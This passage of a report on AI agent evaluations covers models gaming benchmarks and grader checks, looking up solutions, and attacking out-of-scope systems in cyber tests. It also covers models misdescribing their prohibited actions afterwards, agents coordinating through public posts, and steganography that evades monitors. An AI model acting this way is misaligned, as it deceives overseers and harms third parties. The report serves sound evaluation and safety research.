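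The early Opus 4.6 model never described its surroundings as simulated, but in 87% of its reasoning passages it treated the systems it was attacking as part of the exercise. Both Opus models seem to have assumed that any system they could reach was a permitted target. Being told that they had no internet access may have encouraged this assumption, since on a network with no outside connection every reachable system does belong to the exercise. Anthropic now advises its partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because an instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open.

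The operational failure remains just as important. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened on isolated machines. The September findings concern what the models did after the isolation failed, and a developer needs to know about both the failure and the models' behavior. In a post on its own incident, AISI (2026) similarly says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

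### Why a simulation cannot settle the question

Four incidents are too few to give a rate, so Anthropic built a simulated version. It gave models a capture-the-flag task on a realistic but fake internet, where the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Researchers counted the runs in which a model did at least one severely harmful thing, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. With 150 runs, the margin of error is at most about 8 percentage points either way, so the drop from Mythos 5 is real within this set-up, but the difference between the two newer models is too small to distinguish them.

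It's much less clear how well these rates predict what models would do on the real internet. In every run where a model caused severe harm, it had expressed the belief that at least part of the situation was fake, and it was right, whereas in the incidents the same belief was wrong. Researchers can't use a simulation to distinguish a model that would stop if the people were real from one that uses "this is simulated" as an excuse, because both go ahead and both are right that they're in a simulation. Making the fake internet more convincing would help, but the researchers would still have to work out whether the model had been convinced. The decisive test would need real victims, so they can't run it.

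The rates are also probably inflated, because an automated auditor ran the scenario and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Nobody knows how often agents in ordinary use face an impossible task with unclear limits. Anthropic has reservations even about the test's ranking of its models.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from AISI, partly addresses the problem by comparing what a model does with what it says when asked. The researchers used simulated copies of AISI's own test. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other providers showed similar problems to a lesser degree. The researchers recommend treating misconduct in a simulation as important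 evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model says the situation is simulated.

That seems right as a default, because a model that can convince itself it is in a simulation can also do so on the real internet, as Mythos 5 did. But this doesn't make the 82% figure a forecast. Asking a model directly is also an imperfect way to measure what it believes while it is acting. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's answers varied with the question's wording and with who the model thought would read them.

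AISI's findings are the closest thing to an outside check on Anthropic's September account, though they concern a different incident. Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the incident period. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published any findings from it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, relied solely on the company's August risk report and did not investigate the incidents.

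### Cutting off the live web

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude had, among other things, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have and got round restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considered the cases significantly less severe than the hacking incidents.

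At least some of these cases involved a tool that Anthropic had given Claude for fetching web pages. Staff knew about the connection but trusted its limits too much, an error closer to AISI's than to the one in Anthropic's own cyber tests. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has now cut live web access for its internal evaluations. AISI also no longer gives its cyber tests open access by default.

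Removing web access protects outsiders, but many people use Claude with web access, so a test without it may understate what the model can do in deployment. Evaluators could substitute a stored or simulated copy of the web. But a model that treats everything around it as fake would then be correct again, and evaluators would again have to guess what it would have done if its surroundings were real.

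## Tool outputs and files that give away the answer

A coding agent without internet access may still find a published answer in the files it reads or the output of the commands it runs. Its evaluators assume that this text contains what the task needs without giving away the solution, and they may not check because tools for reading files and running commands look harmless. But a file-reading tool returns whatever is on the disk, and the people who built the task may not know everything that is there.

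Tests built from real bugs are especially likely to give away the answer, because the fix may have been public for years by the time an evaluator runs the task. SWE-bench and its successors, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, give an agent a public program to fix, in the version just before its developers fixed the bug. The hidden tests that grade the agent's attempt come from the developers' original fix.

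### How an answer reaches the agent

The simplest way for a model to get the answer is to find it through a web search. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from past human competitions. Competitors often post walkthroughs afterwards, and some include the flag, the string that proves a challenge has been solved. In other cases the test itself is online. CAISI's *Background* describes how Scale AI, an independent evaluator, caught models looking up the answers to test questions. Blocking Hugging Face, which hosted many of the tests, lowered the models' performance by about 15%.

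An agent can also find the answer in a newer version of the code. CAISI used to allow internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install the software packages a task required. It later found that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, had used this access to read current versions of the programs, where the developers had already fixed the bugs.

Sometimes the test machine already holds newer code that contains the fix. Git, the software most programmers use to track changes, stores a project's versions together, and restoring an older version does not delete the later ones. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) explains that the public test machines for SWE-Bench Pro could still hold versions from after the fix, which an agent could read with ordinary commands. The paper distinguishes this leak from training-data contamination, where a model saw the answer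 in training. If developers fixed a bug after the model's release, the fix can't be in its training data, but it can still be on the test machine. To measure the effect, the researchers compare a model's pass rate on the original machine with its rate on a copy without the later versions.

CAISI discovered that agents had found the solution string for a Cybench challenge in a configuration file, where someone had left it by accident. Task descriptions can also give away answers. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers reviewed all 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro and found 22 whose instructions gave away part of the solution or the tests, for example by naming the block of code to change. The engineers also rejected 26 other reports of leaked solutions, most of which came from an AI agent's audit, so a count of suspected leaks can be too high.

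A tool output can prompt an agent to look for the answer even if it contains no part of that answer. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study from the coding-tool company Cursor, describes an agent that tried to reproduce a bug using the copy of the program installed on its machine. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and began searching for the fix.

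### What CAISI found in its own logs

In November 2025, CAISI published the results of searching its old transcripts for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it, in a way that undermines the measurement. They divide it into solution contamination, where a model gets information that improperly reveals the solution, and grader gaming, where a model exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring to get a high score without doing the intended work.

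| Test | What the models did | Category | Share of logs with a success due to cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or walkthroughs online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read newer versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to fit the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Crashed the target server without using the specified flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

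CVE-Bench tests whether an agent can exploit a known security flaw, and its grader checks for an effect such as the server becoming unresponsive. Several models overloaded the server instead, and the grader recorded a success even though they had not shown that they could exploit the flaw.

All four percentages are lower bounds. People checked every success that CAISI counted, but the search tool may have missed others. The figures also leave out failed attempts, which were much more common. On Cybench, every model tried at least once to guess a flag from the wording of the challenge, and none guessed right.

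The rates also differed between models, which the averages don't show. CAISI ran 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks once per model and names five models. Both successful lookups came from o3, and all five cases of grader gaming came from o4-mini, another OpenAI model. These were 0.4% of o3's runs and 1.0% of o4-mini's, which are small rates but several times the figures in the table.

A later study found far more cheating on Cybench. In *Every Model Cheats*, from the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 mostly newer models on 23 of the challenges and found that 37.1% of passes involved cheating. CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all logs, not just passes. The comparable figure for Kouremetis is about 15% of all runs, since the models passed 41.5% of runs in total and 26.1% without cheating.

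That is still roughly fifty times as high. The newer models are probably better at finding things, and Kouremetis gave every agent dedicated web search tools. Kouremetis also used a broader counting rule, which included any pass with signs of cheating, while CAISI counted successes that were due to cheating. Neither evaluator had told the models not to look up the answers, at least under the study's baseline prompt.

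### How much the lookups add to a score

An agent that looked up an answer might have solved the task anyway, so the share of answers it looked up is a poor measure of how much its score is inflated.

Jain reports that another AI model read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro and judged that the agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes. Those successes made up about 55 percentage points of the original score, but when Jain's team sealed the code history and restricted internet access, the score fell by only 14 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the whole drop came from those tasks, the model could solve roughly three-quarters of them without retrieving the fix.

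Dan and colleagues report a similar proportion. A leading model passed 351 tasks on which it had copied reference solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub, and it still passed 237 of them (68%) with GitHub blocked. Both comparisons are approximate, because results vary from run to run and a restricted network also blocks legitimate uses. Still, they suggest that evaluators would understate what the model can do if they counted every retrieved answer as a failure, and overstate it if they counted every one as a success. Evaluators need to rerun the tasks with the channel closed.

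METR (2026) encountered this problem in June when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

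| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the test's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. To judge whether the model was dangerous, it relied on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI has warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. Here, an argument that the model is not capable enough to be dangerous would be quite different if it used the 11-hour figure instead of the 270-hour one.

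Lookups can also change which model appears better. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test, Cursor's own model Composer 2.5 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 79.2% to 76.3% under the usual conditions. In the restricted version, Composer 2.5 fell to 71.6%, while Opus 4.6 stayed almost level at 76.1%. CAISI points out that this kind of leak puts models that keep to the spirit of the task at a disadvantage.

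### When the harness hands over the answer

The harness can also supply an answer that the model never looked for. *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one harness inserted full solutions for 107 of 307 problems. Correcting another submission in the study lowered its score from 81.8% to about 71.7% and its rank from 1st to 14th.

A score inflated by a solution that came with the task is as misleading as one that a model inflated by searching. But it is almost no evidence about the model's conduct, because a scrupulous model and an unscrupulous one would both use the solution they were given. Searching for the answer is better evidence of how a model behaves, particularly if the instructions forbade it.

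The rules for Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard distinguish between "reward hacking", in which a model exploits a loophole, and "cheating", in which a submitter alters the test or gives the agent information about specific tasks. A run with reward hacking scores zero, while a submission that involves cheating is removed entirely.

Terminal-Bench removed a submission called OB-1, whose makers had stored encrypted solutions inside the agent's program and later apologised. It also removed Pilot, which had uploaded each task's test folder during set-up. Pilot's makers said the upload was accidentally left in from code they had adapted for the submission. The score was unusable even if that is true.

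A third agent, ForgeCode, is harder to classify. It begins each task by writing a file of guidance for itself, and the Terminal-Bench team found that in multiple runs the agent had downloaded the solution and put it in that file. The team changed the scores for those runs to zero and left the submission up. Their short account doesn't make clear whether the model or the harness was responsible for the download. To find out, someone would have to run the same model in a different harness, or read the harness's instructions.

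The word "cheating" therefore means different things in different reports. Terminal-Bench uses it for something a submitter did. CAISI uses it whenever a model exploits a gap, whether or not the model knew better, because CAISI is concerned with whether the score is valid. AISI uses it in a more ordinary sense, for a model that goes outside its task or breaks the rules. Their "cheating rates" can't be compared directly.

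### Searching when there is nothing to find

Removing the answer and checking whether the model still looks for it is one way to isolate the model's contribution. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 hard repair tasks from three large public programs, with three runs per task. The machine had no network access and no later versions of the code, and every model used the same harness.

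Nearly every model searched for the answer. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which was flagged on one task out of 20, and Gui considers that case ordinary engineering because the task was to repair a build system. The agents usually tried the task honestly first and searched when they got stuck. They checked the project's history for a later fix, and when that failed, some searched the rest of the machine for newer code or hidden tests. They made few or no such searches on the easiest tasks.

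No answer could leak, so these searches can't have inflated any score. They are evidence about the models, though some of it can be read more charitably. The agents could read files but not change anything, so when they got stuck they could do little except look around. According to Gui, the instructions asked the model to act as a coding agent and reason step by step, and did not forbid it to look elsewhere. Looking through installed software can also be a normal part of repairing a program, as Gui accepts in the case of the build system.

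Gui attributes this shortcut to training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, since developers train coding agents on tasks of the same form and reward them for passing the tests. But the study observed only finished models, so it can't show where the habit came from. Closing the channel corrects the score but doesn't remove the habit, so the same model is likely to search for the answers again in a less carefully prepared environment.

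### AISI's analysis of its cyber tests

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, examines hacking tests in which each task has a defined scope. AISI counts an action as cheating if the model takes it as a shortcut to the goal and it is either out of scope or explicitly forbidden. An AI monitor read the transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and labelled the attempts.

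All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts, which range from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. If every model had about 475 runs, each rate has a margin of error of roughly 3 percentage points, so the difference between the highest and lowest is probably real, but GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 (11.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%) can't be ranked. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated.

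Common attempts to cheat included searching the internet for solutions and probing the evaluation software for the answer. In one accidentally unsolvable task, a model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems and set off a security alert. The rates are lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed attempts. AISI staff review transcripts by hand before publishing capability scores, and AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating remains, so the rates don't show that the published scores are inflated. This assurance depends on cheating being visible in the transcripts and on reviewers recognising it.

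AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Even when a model acknowledged an action, it often described it as allowed.

The models' written reasoning was not much more informative. In 87% of cases, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action, because it decides how much to write at each step. In 40% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign that the action was unauthorised. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

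AISI allows that a denial could mean either that a model was hiding something or that it had honestly misunderstood the rules. Rules can be unclear, and CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives several examples from CAISI's own prompts. One prompt forbade models to look up any additional information about a vulnerability, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download the affected program's source code. A model that took the rule literally would have been at a disadvantage.

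Kouremetis tested how much clear rules reduce cheating. With a neutral prompt, the models cheated or tried to in 33.0% of runs. When the prompt listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%. Much of the original behaviour therefore depended on what the models had been told. The remaining cases are stronger evidence against the models, since they could hardly have misunderstood the rules. Four models cheated more under some of the stricter prompts, but with only 23 tasks per model and prompt, one or two runs could account for a small rise.

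*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, from the AI company Poolside, argues that once an agent has enough tools, preventing cheating depends less on locking down the environment than on clearer instructions and penalties for misbehaviour. Kouremetis's results support the claim about instructions. But a cheating rate of 8.5% is still high enough to distort a comparison between similar models, so a trustworthy score also requires keeping the answer out of reach.

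### Whether looking things up should count

An agent that finds an existing fix may be doing what its user wants. Like the coding agent's accidental online score, the lookup spoils a test only if the test is meant to measure something else, such as how the agent handles bugs nobody has fixed.

Blocking all internet access also cuts off legitimate uses. CAISI found that agents mostly used the internet to install software, and in its hacking tests they also consulted documentation and a public database of factored numbers. CAISI decided to run its coding tests fully offline, and to allow package installation and access to a list of approved sites in its hacking tests.

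A model tested offline may still remember a public fix from its training, so its score doesn't measure only problem-solving. Gui counts this as honest work because the knowledge was already in the model when the run began. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their network restrictions do not prevent it. A remembered fix is as unhelpful as a downloaded one for predicting how the agent will handle new bugs.

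Jain prefers tests built from private code. The agent can then search as freely as it would in real use, because nobody has published the fix. This largely removes the conflict between making tests realistic and preventing leaks, provided the code stays private and no copy of the answer is on the machine. But outsiders can't inspect the tasks for the kinds of faults that Dan and colleagues found in a public test.

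Readers of results from a public test at least need to know which channels were open. CAISI discovered from transcripts that other evaluators had posted that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI had been running it with access. It was unclear from the test's documentation which set-up to use. CAISI now recommends that test developers specify what an agent should be able to do, including whether it can use the internet, and which rules belong in the prompt.

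## Stored data that connects runs assumed to be separate

An agent can also get help from an earlier run of the same test. Suppose the coding agent's evaluators have removed the published fix from the machine, cut the internet connection, and started 100 runs of one task. If the agent leaves a working repair in a temporary folder during run 12 and nobody clears the folder, the agent in run 13 can open the repair and reuse it. The transcript of run 13 will show the agent reading a file, which coding agents do all the time. The evaluators will count two successes, although the agent solved the problem only once.

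Their count assumes that each run starts clean and leaves nothing behind. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) divides this assumption into outcome finality, which means that nothing after the end of a run can change its result, and cross-unit separation, which means that no run can change the conditions of another. Either can hold without the other. For example, if evaluators wait for a slow database to save the agent's last change, they will score that run correctly, but the change may still be there when the next run begins.

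Casheekar and Tangirala demonstrated both problems by replaying a fixed set of agent actions. The agent asked a service to save a value, and the service did so either at once or after a delay of up to a quarter of a second. Scoring as soon as the agent stopped gave 50 successes in 200 runs, while waiting for the service to finish gave 200. When two consecutive runs used the same service, the first changed the second's result in 150 of 200 pairs. With separate storage or a verified reset, the first run never affected the second. The researchers chose the delays themselves, so the counts don't show how common the problems are in real tests.

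They also reviewed the public documentation of ten agent tests. The documentation for eight explicitly describes how stored data is reset or why it is kept, but only three include explicit evidence that runs are separate. Six don't mention whether programs the agent started have finished before scoring. One reviewer classified the documentation, and the organisations behind the tests may have safeguards they haven't described.

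### Side paths between runs

A side path is a channel that exists for convenience and that nobody listed, such as the temporary folder. Another is a cache, which keeps copies of downloaded software to speed up later installations. If an earlier run downloaded a newer version of the program under repair, the cache may contain the fix. In tests where an agent operates a desktop, text copied during one run can stay on the clipboard until something replaces it. Evaluators may also give every run access to one shared folder to make the results easier to collect.

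Long-term memory features carry information between sessions by design. The software saves notes or summaries and adds the relevant ones to later prompts. As *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out, summarising a conversation is then a way of writing to storage. Evaluators probably know when a product has such a feature, but they still have to make sure that it is off or that each run starts with its own empty memory.

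Runs that happen at the same time can be connected through a shared network. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined 14 set-ups for testing agents and found possible paths between runs that were supposed to be independent. With the default settings of one coding harness, two separate containers (isolated environments on the same computer) joined the same network, and the researchers could pass data from one to the other. Another harness gave each run its own network, and the same kind of transfer failed. The researchers told the receiving container where to look, so they did not show that an agent would find the path itself. An evaluator who checks only for internet access could miss such a path, because a machine with no internet connection can still reach others on its local network.

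The grader can change stored data too. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a test whose scoring step resets the database to work out the correct answer and never restores it. This doesn't affect the first score, but a harness that reads the database again afterwards, as the researchers' did, grades a state that the agent did not leave. The researchers recalculated success for 4,320 runs.

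Evaluators can close some of these paths and leave others open, so readers learn little from a bare statement that runs were "isolated". An audit of *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents with memory, found that agents could read outside their working folder and that the judging program could reach hidden solutions. Those files were then removed from the containers. *DreamBench-SWE* now claims isolation only for files, because the agent still needs a network connection to reach the model.

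### Results left in computer memory

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that writes CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported that the system matched or beat the standard version on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those tasks. A few kernels ran at least 50 times faster. The tasks came from KernelBench, a public test that checks whether each kernel gives the right output and then times it.

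Outsiders could not reproduce the speed-ups Sakana claimed for its AI CUDA Engineer. Within days Sakana apologised, in a statement that Halfacree (2025) quotes in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana had assumed that every kernel it timed had passed that check, but a kernel that avoids the check can look fast because it doesn't do the required computation.

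Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the group that made the test, lists leftover memory among known problems. The grader's own correct result can remain in memory, and the grader may then credit it to a kernel that computed nothing. The group also changed some tasks that had carried hidden data from one call to the next, making that data an explicit input and output.

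It is hard to say how much the memory flaw alone added to Sakana's results. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that a later version of the system had an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 when they excluded flawed tasks. But they excluded more than 80 of 200 tasks, mostly because the standard version used for comparison was needlessly slow, so the drop mainly reflects the effect of bad tasks rather than the memory flaw.

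Speed has an advantage over most scores because physics limits it. The Stanford group calculates that one large matrix multiplication needs at least 0.138 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100 chip, so any faster result must be wrong. A pass rate on coding tasks can't be checked this way, because any score up to 100% is possible.

### Traces on public websites

Resetting the test machine doesn't remove what an agent has sent to someone else's website. In BrowseComp, agents search the web for hard-to-find facts. Some commercial sites automatically turn each search query into a permanent public page. According to *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a commentary on Anthropic's 2026 account of the problem, agents' queries had created such pages, and later agents came across them. One agent correctly concluded that other AI agents had already searched for answers to the same puzzle.

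The pages can affect a later agent even if they don't contain the answer. A query can reveal how an earlier agent broke the question down or what it suspected the answer was. It can also reveal that the later agent is being tested, which could change that agent's behaviour. According to the commentary, the problem will grow because every evaluation adds more pages. That seems plausible for a popular test, but one reader asked what an agent would gain from knowing about an earlier search, and nobody in the discussion had measured this.

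Anthropic did lower its BrowseComp scores after a better cheating detector flagged unintended solutions, according to the March 2026 revision of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. The best single-agent score fell from 83.97% to 83.73% after Anthropic marked three answers wrong. For a group of agents working together, the detector flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and eight answers were still correct, so that score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. These corrections cover unintended solutions and don't estimate how the search pages affected the scores.

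UK AISI reports that in its cyber test, an agent deliberately left public messages on GitHub, which later agents found and used. The agent offered to collaborate with others working on the same challenge and explained how to reuse accounts and other material it had left there. The 21% rate of misconduct for Mythos 5 is calculated as if its 43 runs were separate. However, AISI describes the 19 actions it catalogued as a few connected behaviours, mostly from one sustained line of activity. If some of the later agents misbehaved because of what they found, the rate overstates how often Mythos 5 starts such behaviour by itself.

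Agents at OpenAI have communicated on a much larger scale. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation of the Hugging Face incident that counted roughly 1,200 participants and more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. They also cite a reconstruction of about 18,000 posts on a public wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. Some of these posts shared answers, so one agent's success could help many others succeed. Nobody has established how the agents first found the message board. They may have had a hidden connection, received the same hints in their tasks, or found it independently.

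Wu and colleagues also tested whether an agent will continue unsafe work that it did not start. They gave agents 20 tasks in four set-ups. The agents took harmful actions in 0% to 5% of tasks on the normal versions, and in 40% to 95% when they inherited a record of unsafe work. The researchers presented this record as the agent's own earlier work, which probably influences an agent more than a stranger's message on a website would. But the gap is large enough that a low rate of harm in clean, isolated runs is weak evidence about agents that can read what others have left.

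### What linked runs cost in precision

Even when stored data doesn't change the average score, linked runs provide less information than separate ones, like the animals from a single herd in Stevenson's work. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the standard correction to safety tests. If n runs fall into groups of m linked runs, the effective number of runs is:

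n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation within a group. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), which traces the method to a 1965 work on surveys, defines ρ as the share of total variance that lies between groups. If ρ is 0, runs in the same group are no more alike than runs in different groups. If ρ is 1, every run in a group has the same result, so the group counts as one observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains.

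If 1,000 runs come in groups of 10, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the effective number of runs is 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 357. If none of the runs produced a harmful event, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.84% on the rate of harmful events, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 separate runs.

| Runs per group (m) | Correlation (ρ) | Effective number out of 1,000 | Upper limit after no events |
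|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 357 | 0.84% |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 48 | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 5 | No useful limit |

The bottom row describes a test in which every run uses the same uncleared disk. Adding more runs would hardly help, because the effective number of independent runs cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 here.

Kaur warns that putting an effective number of runs into a formula for independent runs gives only a rough answer, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the event rate vary between groups. For the 1,000 runs in groups of 10, with ρ still at 0.2, that model gives a limit of about 0.56%. The shortcut's limit is too high in this case, but both methods give a limit above 0.3%.

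Evaluators can't estimate the correlation ρ from a test with no events, because every result is the same. They have to borrow a value from other data or try several. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt, which reduced the effective sample size from 2,400 to 407. Those answers were correlated because they shared a prompt, not because of stored data, so repeated runs of one task are likely to be correlated even on perfectly clean machines. A side path can add to that correlation.

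The formula also corrects only for lost precision, by widening the margin of error. If run 13 copies the repair from run 12, the score is too high as well as less certain, and the formula doesn't lower it.

### Tested without memory, deployed with it

If testers clear all stored data between runs, they get a valid measurement of an agent with no memory of earlier runs, but many people will use an agent that remembers months of earlier work.

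In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured how an agent's behaviour changes as ordinary, harmless memories build up. In one of their examples, a medical practice's AI assistant stores notes about a diabetic patient. When another diabetic patient asks about medication, the assistant includes the first patient's details in its reply. Nobody attacks the system, and each step in storing and finding the notes works as intended.

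Counting such mistakes over time would be misleading. When the researchers ran an assistant on real emails from Enron, an energy company heading for collapse, violations accumulated with and without memory because the emails were becoming more sensitive. To change only the memory, they copied it after every 200 interactions and asked the same 40 questions each time, saving nothing from the answers. They attributed a violation to memory only if the same model without memory gave a safe answer and the unsafe content could have come from a stored item. This method does not count harm that memory prevents, but agents without memory also did better in an initial comparison of all violations.

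In two simulated offices, the rate of violations due to memory generally rose as the memory grew. It reached about 30% to 50% for designs that searched widely through old records, and often stayed at 10% to 20% for one that favoured recent messages. The researchers chose questions on which at least one design had failed in a pilot, so these rates are not estimates for everyday use. Randomly chosen questions showed the same upward trend at lower rates. Shuffling past interactions changed the size of the effect for some designs but did not remove it, so the amount of stored content seems to matter more than its order.

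The researchers also tested agents that can read files and run commands, using three Claude models and GPT-5.4 on two platforms. They filled the agents' memory with up to 20,000 tokens (fragments of text) from unrelated routine work. Agents exposed passwords and other credentials more often as memory grew, in all seven combinations of model and platform tested. GPT-5.4's exposure rate reached 10% on one platform and 30% on the other, but that is a difference of only four tasks out of 20, so it is weak evidence that one platform is safer. The consistent rise across combinations is more convincing. No agent pointed out that its actions were unsafe.

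Misleading content in an agent's long-term memory can also affect its behaviour in a new session. In an experiment in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026), this happened in 17.8% to 75.6% of cases on average when the agent had no web search, depending on the prompt about saving information.

A test without memory can also understate an agent's abilities. *MemGUI-Bench* (2026) gave agents that operate mobile phones up to three attempts at each task. Agent-S2, which has long-term memory, solved 50.0% of single-app tasks on its first attempt and 78.6% within three. On four-app tasks, its success rate rose from 10.0% to 30.0%. Some of this gain could come from having more tries, but most agents without dedicated memory barely improved after the first attempt. An argument that an agent is too weak to be dangerous therefore should not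 rely on its first-attempt success rate with an empty memory if the deployed agent can learn from its failures.

When the assistant being tested keeps its memory, the trials are again not independent. Casheekar and Tangirala argue that the whole history of an assistant meant to remember should count as one unit, so 1,000 tasks for one assistant are not 1,000 separate trials. Al-Tawaha and colleagues used frozen copies to prevent one test question from affecting the next, but the answers to all 40 questions still depend on the same history. To learn how much results vary between users, evaluators need many assistants with different histories, which takes far more resources than asking one assistant more questions.

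## Text that carries hidden information

A person can read all of a text and still miss information in it, because of steganography, which means hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text or data. For example, when two words would do equally well, the choice between them can carry a meaning for readers who know what to look for, in a sentence that looks normal to everyone else. A reviewer who reads every file the coding agent leaves behind and finds only ordinary notes about the program will probably conclude that the notes pass nothing else on to later runs. That conclusion wrongly assumes that the reviewer has seen all the information in the notes.

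People who monitor AI models often assume that outsiders can understand a model's written reasoning. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) points out that existing ways of checking this reasoning depend on that assumption without stating it.

### The prisoners' problem

In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners who want to plan an escape. They can communicate only through the warden, who reads their messages and delivers only those that look harmless, so they have to hide the plan inside an innocent-looking letter.

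Christian Cachin turned the warden's task into a statistical test in 1998. As Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, sets it out, ordinary letters follow one probability distribution, P_C, and letters with a hidden message follow another, P_S. The warden sees a letter and has to decide which distribution it came from. The difficulty depends on the relative entropy between the two:

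D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(c) log₂ [P_C(c) / P_S(c)]

The sum runs over every possible letter c. It is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as hiding messages makes some letters more or less common. Cachin calls a hiding method ε-secure if the relative entropy is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero.

This definition limits every possible detector. Let α be the share of ordinary letters that the warden wrongly flags, and β the share of message-bearing letters that he misses. Reducing a letter to a yes-or-no verdict can't increase the relative entropy, so:

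α log₂[α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) log₂[(1 − α) / β] ≤ ε

If the warden never flags an ordinary letter, this simplifies to β ≥ 2^(−ε). At ε = 0.1, he misses at least 93% of the hidden messages. Accepting some false alarms doesn't help much when ε is small. At ε = 0.01, a warden who wrongly flags 5% of ordinary letters can catch at most about 8% of those with hidden messages.

The warden has a better chance of detecting hidden messages if the prisoners write often. Over n independent letters, the relative entropies add up to nε, so a warden who raises no false alarms must miss at least a fraction 2^(−nε) of the series that carry hidden messages. At ε = 0.01, that minimum is 50% for 100 letters and 0.1% for 1,000. A warden who keeps the letters and analyses them together may therefore notice what he would miss in any single one, unless ε is zero, in which case more letters do not help.

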